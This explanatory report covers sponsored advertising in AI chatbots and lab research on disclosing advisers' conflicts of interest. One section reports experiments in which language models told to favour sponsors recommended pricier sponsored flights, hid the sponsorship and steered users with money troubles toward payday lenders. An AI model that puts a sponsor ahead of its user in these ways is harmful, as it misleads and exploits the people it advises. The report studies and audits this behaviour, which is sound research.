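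The available evidence is consistent with that promise. Every ad in SE Ranking's data appeared below the answer, and the academic audit also found that ads were clearly separated from the response text. Deda reports that ChatGPT cited the advertiser's website as a source in 3.63% of cases and mentioned the brand in 4.44%. But these figures don't show whether advertising changed the answers. Researchers would also need to know how often ChatGPT mentions the same brands in reply to the same prompts when they aren't advertising. If that rate were also about 4%, the ads would seem to make no difference, while a rate of 1% would be suspicious. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that without access to the training data or fine-tuning, users cannot audit whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted the answers to favour a product.

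### Beside the answer or inside it

A labelled ad beside an answer doesn't change the advice, and the user can recognise the ad as an attempt to sell her something and discount it. A sponsor who influences the answer itself can change "buy B" to "buy A", or get A's poor battery left out, and the user sees only advice. In the earlier calculation, q was the chance that a payment had dictated the recommendation. A separate ad leaves q at zero, while a sponsored recommendation raises it without any sign to the buyer that she should trust the advice less.

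*Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (2025) describes a "fake friend dilemma", in which a conversational agent may exploit a user's trust to pursue other objectives. US Senator Markey's office warned in a letter that companies could make ads in a conversation look identical to any other reply.

Some features combine advertising with conversation. ChatGPT users can share an ad with the chatbot and ask about it, and OpenAI promises that advertisers don't influence those replies. Users can also message some advertisers through their ads. They are then talking to a seller inside an app they normally use for advice, and may not distinguish the seller from the adviser.

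### Where a sponsor can enter

The easiest way to change an assistant's answers is through the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions. Developers train models to give it priority over the user's messages, so a model tends to follow the operator's preference when the two conflict. For *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), researchers instructed ChatGPT to mention a brand favorably when the topic was relevant and to tailor the promotion to the user. *Commercialized Generative AI* (2023) had already found that basic prompting was enough to blend ads into search answers from GPT-4 and You Chat. The operator doesn't need to retrain the model and can change sponsors by editing a line of text.

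A sponsor can also influence what the model reads. Many assistants search for information before they answer, and the search system might pass the model descriptions of only five vacuum cleaners out of fifty. If a manufacturer can pay for one of the five places, or a shop leaves out a rival's machine, even an honest model will be choosing from a biased list, though every reason it gives may be true. Sponsors can reach AI agents, which carry out tasks with outside software, in a similar way. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures servers that deliver ads through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools and data.

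Other methods insert the sponsor into the text itself. *PILA* (2026) presents a "plug-and-play" technique for this. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) surveys auction designs for such ads, including some that work on single tokens, the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time. In an invented example, an assistant is about to name a product, with a 30% chance of writing "A" and a 70% chance of writing "B". The maker of A supplies its own model, which would write "A" 90% of the time, and its bid gives that model a quarter of the weight. The chance of "A" rises to 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 90%, or 45%. A reader couldn't detect the change from a single answer. These are research proposals, not evidence that any company sells influence this way.

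Training is the hardest route to detect because it leaves no instruction that could leak and no inserted sentence to find. A provider could reward a model for sales, just as it can for good ratings or return visits, and the model would then favour the sponsor. But retraining is slow and can have side effects, while advertising campaigns change from month to month. Training would therefore suit a lasting interest, such as promoting the provider's own products, better than selling ads.

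### Models instructed to favour a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 models from seven families respond to an operator's instructions. They identified seven ways in which an assistant could put a sponsor ahead of the user, drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation and on American advertising law. The assistant could:

- recommend a dearer sponsored product over an equivalent cheaper one
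- interrupt a purchase to suggest a sponsor's product
- describe the sponsored product with lies or flattery
- hide the sponsorship
- hide the product's flaws
- send the user to a paid service for a task it could do itself
- recommend a sponsored service that would harm the user.

In most of the tests, the model played an assistant on a flight-booking site. The researchers named three randomly chosen airlines as sponsors in the system prompt. They either asked the model to "prioritize displaying" the sponsors' flights, asked it to try to guide customers towards buying them, or told it that company guidelines recommended favouring them. The choice of wording made no significant difference. The customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model could choose between a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and another at $500 to $699. At the midpoints of those ranges, the sponsored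 flight costs 2.25 times as much, though Wu and colleagues describe it as almost twice as expensive.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In another test, the customer asked the model to book the cheaper flight. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight anyway, usually without making the sponsorship clear. The table shows results for five of the models.

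| Model | Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight | Brought up a sponsored flight without disclosing the sponsorship (share of the cases where it brought one up) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | about 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | about 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | about 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

Of the five models, Claude Opus 4.5 was the least likely to recommend the sponsored flight but the most likely not to disclose that it was sponsored. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, but Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted in about 96% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did.

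In two more tests, the researchers told a general assistant to promote certain companies "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". In the first, a user asked for help with a maths problem. Every model tried to solve it, but Grok 4.1 Fast also recommended a sponsored study service in 47% of its replies and Claude Opus 4.5 in 25%. GPT-5.1 never did. In the second, the user was short of money for rent or insulin, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended them at most 1% of the time, and every other model tested did so at least 60% of the time.

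### Reasoning and the customer's wealth

Models recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off. The researchers described some customers as neurosurgeons or senior attorneys, for example, and others as warehouse or fast-food workers. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight, which was more expensive, to 64.1% of the first group and 48.6% of the second. Letting the models reason before answering widened the gap, raising the rate by 17.5 percentage points for richer customers and lowering it by 9 points for poorer ones, although the decrease was not statistically significant.

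The descriptions gave customers different reasons for travelling as well as different levels of wealth. The richer customers were going to a concert, a holiday or a professional retreat, while the poorer ones were dealing with a landlord or a relative who needed care, so some models may have been responding to the reason for the trip. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by stating how much money the customer had. They modelled the burden of a price as the price divided by the customer's wealth, so an extra $750 is 150% of what a customer with $500 has and less than 0.4% of what a customer with $200,000 has. Most models became more willing to recommend the more expensive flight as this burden shrank, even though richer customers also get nothing for the extra money.

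The models responded much less consistently to the site's commission, which the researchers set at 1%, 10% or 20%. They seem to have followed the operator's request without working out how much commission it would earn. Even when customers could afford neither flight, the models recommended the more expensive one 31.5% of the time on average, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so for 93.3% of the poorer customers when it reasoned before answering.

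Telling a model to act only in the customer's interests usually reduced the bias but seldom removed it. In GPT-5.1, the instruction increased the bias, and the model often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. An operator that wants its assistant to put customers first therefore has to test the model it uses, because the instruction alone may not be enough.

### Repeating the experiment

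Maier and colleagues repeated these tests on ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Their first attempt, which followed the published description, went wrong in three ways. The language model that judged the replies ran out of room before giving its verdict, so the models seemed to favor the sponsored flight only 4.7% of the time. Several models' replies looked empty because they arrived in an unexpected field. The judge also read the models' private reasoning, found the word "sponsoring" there and wrongly concluded that the customer had learned of the sponsorship, which cut the measured concealment rate to 3%.

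With these problems fixed, the ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. All ten recommended it more often to richer customers. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 percentage points, while changing the commission had little effect. The main pattern therefore holds in models that Wu and colleagues had not tested.

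The exact figures are less certain. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight only 45% of the time, well below the original result, and Maier and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had updated the model since the original study. They could not get access to GPT-5.1 and chose not to test Grok, Gemini or Claude, so their work doesn't check the 83% figure for Grok. The results also depended on the judge. Three judges given the same replies from the open models put the sponsored rate at 47%, 65% and 71%. They disagreed even more about whether a reply had concealed a sponsorship, so the second column of the table above is less reliable than the first.

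Maier and colleagues also present their baseline coefficient for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.81, as a close match to Wu and colleagues' original 0.86, but the two numbers may be on different scales. The 0.81 is in log-odds, which converts to a probability of about 69%. Wu and colleagues' baselines all lie between 0 and 1, which suggests that they are already probabilities.

The open models promoted a payday lender in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers identified promotion by searching the replies for company names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a warning against such loans would also have counted. From a check of 30 replies, they estimated that this inflated the figures by less than 2%. A sample that small can't rule out an error of nearly 10%, but even then the great majority of replies would have recommended a lender.

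### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues then added a short request to the customer's message. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the customer added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
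| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

Asking for a table cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in the open models and eliminated them in the OpenAI models. This worked better than anything the researchers tried from the operator's side. Telling GPT-4o in the system prompt to serve only the customer lowered its rate of sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%.

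The table may explain only part of the effect, because the request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. In the open models, that instruction alone worked almost as well. Price is a good rule for choosing between two similar flights, but someone buying a vacuum cleaner also cares about suction, noise and durability, and might not know which rule to give. The experiment doesn't show whether a table would help without a rule.

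The models were also given both flights. If a sponsor had paid to keep the cheaper one out of the search results, even a neutral table would have omitted it. Some people ask for comparisons out of habit, but a user who believes that the assistant has nothing to gain has little reason to take such precautions.

### Willingness to comply and actual practice

The researchers in these experiments told the models to favour sponsors. The results therefore show that many models will follow such an instruction, but not that any product on the market is biased in this way. Grok's 83% figure comes from this setup and is not the rate at which it misleads its users. For ChatGPT, the evidence points against such bias. OpenAI says that advertisers cannot shape its answers, and both studies of its ads found them outside the text of the answers.

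The objection is weaker for assistants run by sellers, because it is natural for a shop to tell its assistant to favour certain products. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* points out that security researchers usually look for outsiders attacking a chatbot, but here the operator who owns the system is responsible, and the harm reaches the customer "through fluent advice". Nobody has established how many of the 10,000 or more websites with chatbots tell them to favour certain products.

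The results measure more than obedience. In the payday loan test, the models were told to promote the lenders only when the user would benefit. Nearly all of them promoted the lenders to people in financial trouble anyway, while Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did. A user's protection from an operator's wishes therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model, and the user of a shop's chatbot may not know which model it runs on.

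The experiments also show how easily a company could break a promise to keep its assistant's answers independent. One sentence in a system prompt changed most models' recommendations, so the promise depends on the company's restraint and on whether outsiders could detect a breach. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* treats detection as a classification problem, in which an auditor sees only an assistant's replies and must decide whether the assistant has a hidden goal. An auditor could ask an assistant the same question many times with different prices and brands, and check whether it keeps recommending one seller even when that seller's product is worse. A customer who asks once sees only one plausible recommendation and can't make this comparison.

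## What disclosure does when the adviser is a person

A customer can't detect a hidden sponsor from a single answer, but someone could tell her about it. Disclosure means telling people that their adviser, or whoever controls the adviser, has a conflict of interest. It is a very common response to conflicts among human advisers. For instance, American business channels require stock analysts to disclose their interests on air, and most medical societies expect doctors to name their funders when they present research.

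Disclosure should help if recipients discount the advice by the right amount and the advice stays the same. But experiments with human advisers show that disclosure can make advice more biased and can make people more likely to follow advice they distrust. In some experiments, disclosure left recipients worse off than if they had heard nothing about the adviser's conflict of interest.

### The coin-jar experiment

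Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had students estimate the value of jars of coins with advice from other students. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, reports that the experiment involved 147 undergraduates and six jars, which held between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and received an adviser's written suggestion.

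An estimator could earn $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, and nothing for a guess more than $5 off. Advisers without a conflict earned money on the same scale. Advisers with a conflict earned more the higher the estimator's guess, up to $5.50 if it was more than $5 too high. Only some estimators with a conflicted adviser read a note, in large bold type, explaining this incentive.

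| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

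Advisers also privately wrote down what they thought each jar was worth, and earned a bonus if they were right. The gap between this figure and their suggestion measures how much they exaggerated, and disclosure more than doubled that gap. Advisers' suggestions rose by $4.00 but estimators' guesses rose by only $1.33, so estimators seem to have discounted the advice, though not by enough. Their errors grew by 30% and their earnings fell by 21%.

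The increases in exaggeration and in estimators' errors were statistically significant. The changes in earnings just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.052 for estimators and 0.07 for advisers), and the increase in discounting could be due to chance.

The jars held $18.16 on average, almost exactly what estimators guessed on average with disclosure. Even advisers with no reason to exaggerate had undervalued most of the jars, so inflated advice pushed the average guess towards the truth. Estimators still made larger errors, because individual guesses can be far too high or too low even when their average is right. To allow for the undervaluing, Cain recalculated everyone's earnings as if each jar had been worth what the advisers without a conflict thought it was. On that basis, disclosure lowered estimators' earnings from $1.89 to $1.42 and raised conflicted advisers' earnings from $2.08 to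 $2.60, and both changes were significant.

### House prices and a replication

Estimators in the coin experiment had little information besides the advice. The main experiment in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) therefore used house prices in Pittsburgh, which people know more about. Cain reports results for this design with 261 participants. Estimators received a photograph, a map and basic facts about four houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers also knew each house's tax valuation and what similar houses had sold for. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers in the disclosure condition had to write by hand how they were paid.

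Conflicted advisers suggested prices $31,351 above their own private estimates without disclosure and $51,562 above them with it. Estimators discounted the suggestions by about $11,200 without disclosure and $25,600 with it. Both differences were statistically significant. The larger discount didn't make up for the higher suggestions, and estimators' earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house. Their guesses were about $8,400 higher on average with disclosure, but that difference could be chance. When advisers had no conflict, disclosing how they were paid made no difference to advisers or estimators.

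From the third house on, everyone learned what the previous house had sold for, but this did not noticeably protect estimators. More practice might have helped, but as Cain points out, most people who buy a house never find out what the others they looked at were worth.

Sah (2019), in *Understanding the (perverse) effects of disclosing conflicts of interest*, repeated the house experiment with slight changes for the recipients. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose their conflict. But Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure made recipients guess higher, guess less accurately or discount the advice more. When she pooled her results with the original ones in a meta-analysis, recipients did earn less with disclosure.

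FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a database of replications, lists Sah's study as a success. That is fair for the findings about advisers. The evidence that recipients lose money is weaker, because it depends on pooling only two studies, one of which is the experiment that first suggested the effect.

### Why advisers exaggerate more

Cain and his colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is strategic exaggeration, inflating advice to make up for an expected discount. Suppose a client thinks a house is worth $190,000 and her adviser wants her to believe $220,000. Her final estimate is a weighted average of her own figure and his. If she gives his figure a weight of 75%, he has to say $230,000. If a disclosure lowers the weight to 50%, he has to say $250,000, and she ends up at $220,000 as before. The disclosure harms her only if she discounts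 less than he expects. If she gave his $250,000 a weight of 60%, for example, she would end up at $226,000.

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) points out that this explanation is puzzling on its own. An adviser who cared only about money and could earn more by exaggerating would already exaggerate as much as possible. Most advisers in these experiments held back, presumably because they felt some duty to the person they were advising.

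The other explanation is moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. An adviser who has warned a client may feel that misleading her is now acceptable. This could explain why disclosure weakens the sense of duty that had limited the adviser's bias.

Two smaller studies in the 2011 paper tested these explanations separately. In one, many of the advisers who changed their advice because of disclosure made it more biased, as strategic exaggeration predicts. A smaller group made it less biased because they expected recipients to reject obviously inflated advice. Loewenstein and colleagues call this strategic restraint. In the other study, participants judged deliberately misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. Loewenstein and colleagues consider this strong evidence for moral licensing, although it shows how people judge such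 advice rather than whether they would give it.

### Why recipients discount too little

To discount advice correctly, a recipient has to know how far the adviser's conflict of interest has shifted it, and disclosures rarely include that. People also tend to think of a conflict as a temptation to lie, though Cain cites research suggesting that most of the resulting bias is unintentional. A client who is sure that her adviser is honest may therefore see no reason to discount at all. Many patients accept that payments might influence doctors in general, but few can imagine payments influencing their own doctor.

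Numbers can also influence people who know they should ignore them, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people lived in the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted their answer to be too high, or too low. Others read that it was random, or that its source might have wanted to influence them one way or the other. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, but the warnings made no significant difference. Even warnings that gave the direction of the bias didn't help, unlike those in the experiment on ChatGPT's political bias, perhaps because the students had no political reason to resist the suggestions.

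Recipients with almost no information of their own are especially vulnerable to biased advice. In the first of three experiments in Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers knew that a 30-by-30 grid contained 409 filled dots, while recipients saw only a 3-by-3 piece of it. Recipients earned money for accurate guesses, and advisers earned money when the guesses were too high. Without disclosure, the advice averaged 29 dots too high and the guesses 14. Disclosure raised these averages to 92 and 100. Recipients who knew about the conflict said they trusted the advice less, but on average their guesses were no lower than the advice. This is clearer evidence of harm to recipients than either house experiment provides, though recipients could hardly form their own opinion in this task.

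### Pressure to follow distrusted advice

People may also follow advice they distrust because refusing it feels awkward. In Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), an adviser recommended one of two dice lotteries to a stranger, who could see all the prizes in both. Lottery A was clearly better, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Conflicted advisers won a prize only if the stranger chose lottery B. Those in the disclosure condition had to write that it was "in my interest that you choose die B". The stranger then chose while the adviser watched.

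The first experiment involved 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh. When the adviser had no conflict of interest, 7% of choosers picked B. When the adviser had a conflict, 42% picked B if it was not disclosed and 76% if it was. Among people whose adviser recommended B, disclosure lowered trust in the advice from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale, but it raised their wish to help the adviser from 3.03 to 3.44 and their discomfort at refusing from 2.57 to 3.14.

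Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, after the American word for a beggar. The disclosure is meant as a warning, but the chooser may hear it as a request for a favour. The researchers varied the situation in five more experiments. The table shows the share of choosers with a conflicted adviser who picked the worse lottery.

| Situation | No disclosure | Adviser disclosed it | Third party disclosed it |
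|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 42% | 76% | not tested |
| Larger prizes | 30% | 75% | not tested |
| Third party compared with adviser | not tested | 75% | 53% |
| Same, varying what the adviser knew | not tested | 77% | 60% if the adviser knew of the disclosure, 43% if not |
| Decision in private | 12% | 42% | not tested |
| Decision in front of the adviser | 21% | 71% | not tested |
| Same, after a chance to change it in private | 21% | 41% | not tested |
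| Adviser knew more about the prizes | 55% | 82% | not tested |

People trusted the advice about equally whether they learned of the conflict of interest from the adviser or from a third party, but they were less likely to follow it when a third party told them. They were even less likely to follow it when they knew the adviser was unaware of the disclosure, because rejecting the advice then couldn't look like refusing to help the adviser. This is good evidence that the pressure to follow the advice comes from what the two people know about each other, not just from knowing that the adviser will gain.

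Some of the compliance may have been ordinary generosity. Counting only the vouchers and gift cards in the original experiment, choosing B cost the chooser $2.50 on average and gave the adviser a roll worth up to $5, which a kind person might think a good trade. Sah and colleagues reply that choosers who received a disclosure were less pleased with their choice, and that many changed their minds once the adviser had left. But disclosure still more than tripled the share choosing B in private. Those choosers may have wanted to help, or they may have minded that the adviser would learn the result later.

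The experiments also provide weak evidence of moral licensing. If the chooser picked B, the adviser could pick either lottery for himself. In the original experiment, 62% of the advisers who had disclosed their conflict took the better lottery, compared with 33% of those who had not. Sah and colleagues suggest that advisers who had not disclosed were trying to persuade themselves that B was a reasonable choice, while those who had disclosed felt less guilty. The second experiment found a smaller, non-significant difference in the same direction.

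The panhandler effect requires a relationship in which the adviser can openly want something for himself. A car salesman can say that he needs one more sale to meet his quota, and a customer may feel sorry for him. The effect is strongest when they meet in person and he sees her decide.

### Fear of implying that the adviser is corrupt

Patients probably feel little need to raise their doctor's income, but they may be afraid of suggesting that the doctor is dishonest, which Loewenstein and colleagues call insinuation anxiety. A patient might turn down a clinical trial because she is happy with her current drug, but once her doctor has told her that he will earn a fee for enrolling her, her refusal can look like an accusation.

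The same three researchers published four experiments on this in 2019. In the first, 112 people imagined being a patient and listened to a recording of a doctor recommending a clinical trial. When he added that he would receive a referral fee, their average trust fell from 4.02 to 3.68 on a five-point scale. They also worried more that if they refused, he would think they considered him biased (up from 2.41 to 3.13). Disclosure did not significantly change whether they would take the advice, perhaps because the lower trust and greater worry cancelled each other out.

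In two larger scenario experiments, with 785 and 485 people, disclosure also increased anxiety and reduced trust, but in both it made people less willing to follow the advice. In the larger experiment, it also made them less willing to help the doctor, so the panhandler effect can't explain the anxiety. A written notice from the receptionist caused less anxiety than hearing it from the doctor, while telling patients that the law required the disclosure made no difference. In the smaller experiment, people reacted much the same to a small conflict of interest as to a large one, although how much they discount the advice should depend on the size of the conflict.

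People may underestimate how awkward refusing would feel in real life. The last experiment therefore took place on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island, where an interviewer offered 253 passengers a choice between $5 in cash and a lottery worth $4.72 on average. Only 8% chose the lottery without advice. This rose to 20% when the interviewer recommended it, and to 42% when he also disclosed that he would earn a small bonus. Adding a remark of similar length about risk had no such effect.

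The ferry result shows that disclosure can increase compliance in a real encounter, but it is less clear that anxiety was the cause. Anxiety rose only slightly overall, and the difference was not quite significant. The whole increase in compliance came from women, 47% of whom chose the lottery after the disclosure, compared with 15% of those who received the advice alone. For men the figures were 29% and 32%. The researchers hadn't predicted this difference between women and men, and the interviewer was always the same middle-aged man, so it may not hold for other advisers. Choosing the lottery also cost a passenger only 28 cents on average and earned the interviewer 50 cents.

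Insinuation anxiety requires a relationship in which the adviser is supposed to put the recipient first. Doubting a used-car salesman's motives doesn't insult him, because he expects it. A doctor, or a friend who sells cars, has more to lose from being doubted. This pressure should therefore be strongest in the professions where people most need honest advice.

### Disclosure as a sign of expertise

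Disclosure can also increase trust. A reader who learns that a camera company pays a blogger to review its products may conclude that the company considers the blogger an expert. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson reported in 2018 that disclosing a conflict of interest could raise trust in bloggers in this way. Cain had earlier suggested something similar about doctors. A patient who hears that a drug's manufacturer funds her doctor's research may decide that the doctor must know the drug well or is being unusually open.

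Both conclusions have some basis. Companies do pay experts, and an adviser who volunteers an awkward fact may well be more honest than one who hides it. But a payment that shows the adviser is knowledgeable is also a reason to expect bias, and a reader who notices only the knowledge will trust the advice too much. The effect therefore seems to depend on people not thinking for long about what the disclosure means, and those who do think about it are more likely to lose trust.

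This effect doesn't depend on a personal relationship, since a reader who never meets the blogger has no reason to fear offending her. It does require that the reader be somewhat unsure how much the adviser knows, and that the payment look like recognition. A commission that every clerk in a shop receives shows nothing about any one clerk's knowledge. A written disclosure from a stranger avoids most of the social pressure in the lottery experiments but could still have this effect. This effect is therefore the most likely of the three to matter when the adviser is a chatbot.

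### Advisers who can refuse the conflict

In all the experiments so far, conflicted advisers could not avoid their conflict of interest, but many real advisers can. A doctor can decline a drug company's gifts, and she may decide they aren't worth having if she would have to disclose them.

Sah and Loewenstein tested this with one change to their dot experiment, letting advisers choose how they were paid. Advisers could take $5 if the recipient guessed accurately, or accept a conflict of interest and take $10 if the guess was at least 100 dots too high. Of the 101 advisers, 63% of those who would not have to disclose their choice accepted the conflict, compared with 33% of those who would have to.

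As a result, disclosure now helped recipients. The advice averaged 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 with it. The share of recipients who guessed within ten dots rose from 14% to 35%, and their average earnings rose from $0.71 to $1.73. Advisers who refused the conflict earned less than those who accepted it. Of those who refused and explained why, 74% gave a purely ethical reason. The few who accepted a conflict and disclosed it did not give significantly more biased advice than those who accepted one without disclosing it. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that moral licensing may not affect people who chose the conflict, since they can't tell themselves it was unavoidable.

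A third experiment, with 248 pairs, added a group of advisers who could decide whether to disclose. Of these advisers, 24% accepted the conflict, compared with 16% under compulsory disclosure and 39% without disclosure. Every adviser in the group who refused the conflict told the recipient so, and 55% of those who accepted it admitted doing so. Recipients guessed accurately about half the time under both voluntary and compulsory disclosure, and 30% of the time without disclosure.

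Voluntary disclosure worked this well partly because recipients were told when an adviser chose not to disclose. In ordinary life, people can easily miss that an adviser has disclosed nothing. Sah and Loewenstein mention that films released without advance screenings for critics earn more than films with bad reviews, because some people don't realise that studios withhold films they expect critics to dislike. If recipients overlook an adviser's silence in the same way, advisers have less reason to avoid conflicts of interest, and compulsory disclosure becomes more important.

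An adviser with no conflict of interest also gains from being able to say so. In one of the experiments with a recorded doctor, patients trusted him more, and worried less about refusing, when he said he had nothing to gain than when he didn't mention the subject. This gives honest advisers a reason to support disclosure rules, as long as recipients believe what they say.

### Second opinions, norms and reputation

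In the last study of the 2011 paper, Cain and colleagues found that recipients discounted biased advice better if they saw unbiased advice beside it. People who received only the biased advice took it almost at face value, with or without disclosure. But Loewenstein and colleagues explain that the comparison helped only when recipients received both pieces of advice at the same time and knew which of the two advisers had a conflict, and when the biased advice was clearly biased. A patient who sees a second doctor a month later, and doesn't know who pays either doctor, meets few of these conditions.

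Disclosure can also remind advisers of what their profession expects. In Sah's *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (2019), disclosure made advice less biased when advisers thought the norm was "clients first" and more biased when they thought it was "self-interests first". This could explain much of the disagreement between experiments. Disclosing a conflict may remind a doctor of her duty to the patient, but a student advising on a jar of coins for money has no profession and may only be reminded that she is there to win. If so, the increase in bias that Sah replicated is real, but people with strong professional norms may be less prone to it.

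Reputation also gives advisers a reason to be honest, since clients can avoid someone who has misled them. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), Deck and Tracy found that advisers with a reputation to protect gave advice with little bias when their conflict of interest was undisclosed, but that with disclosure their advice became biased in ways recipients had trouble detecting. Requiring disclosure could therefore weaken the protection that reputation already provides.

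In other experiments, cited by Sah and colleagues, disclosure instead reduced bias when the same two people dealt with each other repeatedly, or when recipients could punish a biased adviser. The results may depend on how easily recipients could recognise bad advice. Punishment and reputation both depend on clients discovering that an adviser misled them. They can discover this when the correct answer soon becomes public, but often not in medicine or investment, where the outcome is an unreliable sign of whether the advice was good.

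### When the advice was good

Discounting an adviser's recommendation protects recipients from biased advice but harms them when the advice is sound. Most experiments on disclosure can't measure this harm, because they give conflicted advisers a reason to recommend the wrong thing.

*Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments, with 1,766 people, in which advisers gave high-quality advice but had to disclose a conflict of interest. Disclosure still lowered recipients' opinion of the advisers, an effect that Sah and Feiler call the disclosure penalty. A patient might stop seeing a good doctor, or leave an illness untreated, because of a disclosed payment that had not affected the doctor's judgement.

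The penalty may be rational. A patient who can't assess the advice has to judge it by the adviser's incentive, and advisers with a conflict of interest give worse advice on average. But the penalty hurts honest advisers and their clients, while a dishonest adviser can offset it by exaggerating. Disclosure is more useful to an honest adviser who recommends against her own interest, because her client can then see that she is giving up money. Sah and Feiler call this the altruistic signal.

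### How far the laboratory results apply

Researchers disagree about how far these results apply to real advisers. The stakes were small, most of the pairs were strangers, and the advisers were usually students or members of the public. Real advisers may have to worry about professional norms, lawsuits and losing clients. Some researchers therefore argue that disclosure works better in practice than in the laboratory, because the experiments left out the conditions that normally make it work.

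Cain and Banker argued the reverse in 2020, that the experiments in which disclosure helps are often unrealistic because they make it too obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A recipient who knows this can safely ignore the advice. In medicine, most bias is unintentional, and a doctor who believes in the treatment she recommends will give sincere and plausible reasons for it. Disclosure helps her patient less because there is no obvious lie to detect.

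This is a fair objection to experiments in which advisers earn money only for wrong answers, and to some of the experiments in which disclosure backfires. The advisers in the lottery experiments knew that A was better and recommended B anyway. A doctor who sincerely believes in a treatment feels no guilt that disclosure could relieve, so moral licensing may affect her less than it affected those advisers.

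The small stakes are a problem too, though Sah and colleagues tested whether they mattered. When they raised the top prize from $20 to $50, disclosure increased compliance at least as much as before. They add that real advisers have more to gain and will press harder. But even with the larger prizes, choosing the worse lottery cost only about $5 on average, less than the adviser stood to gain. A client who buys an unsuitable pension to please a salesman may lose many times his commission, so she might be more willing to refuse.

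Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Deck and Tracy summarise several studies of laws that require drug companies to report their payments to doctors. After Massachusetts passed such a law, doctors prescribed fewer branded antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, but also fewer generic ones. The fall in generic prescriptions is hard to explain if the law worked only by reducing the influence of payments, since companies pay doctors mainly to promote brands. A federal law had little effect on the average payment, and companies later paid larger sums to fewer doctors. In states that made payments public, payments fell for doctors who had been accepting less than $100 and rose for those who had been accepting more.

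The fall in small payments fits the idea that advisers will give up a conflict they would have to disclose. But Sah and Loewenstein had expected disclosure to discourage large conflicts as well, because a paid holiday, though more tempting than a free pen, is also more damaging to a doctor's reputation. The rise in large payments suggests that for some doctors the money matters more than the reputation. These laws also require payments to be published in a database, but don't require the doctor to mention them to the patient, so their effects show little about pressure during a consultation.

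Cain himself warns against concluding that disclosure usually does harm, since nobody has tested a representative sample of disclosures. He expects disclosure to help people who deal with conflicted advisers often enough to know how much to discount their advice, such as institutional investors, and to help patients and home buyers much less. The effect in each case depends on which of the following mechanisms operate.

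| Mechanism | Effect of disclosure | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Recipients rely less on the advice, which helps if it is biased and harms them if it is good | They notice the disclosure and can judge the size of the bias, for example by comparing unbiased advice |
| Strategic exaggeration | Advice becomes more biased | The adviser expects a discount and thinks recipients won't notice the exaggeration |
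| Strategic restraint | Advice becomes less biased | The adviser expects recipients to reject extreme advice |
| Moral licensing | Advice becomes more biased | The adviser can't avoid the conflict and feels that the warning is enough |
| Panhandler effect | Recipients trust the advice less but feel pressure to follow it | The adviser may openly want something, discloses it in person and sees the decision |
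| Insinuation anxiety | Recipients trust the advice less but fear giving offence by refusing | Recipients expect the adviser to put them first, and the adviser makes the disclosure |
| Sign of expertise | Recipients trust the adviser more | They think little about the disclosure, and the payment looks like recognition |
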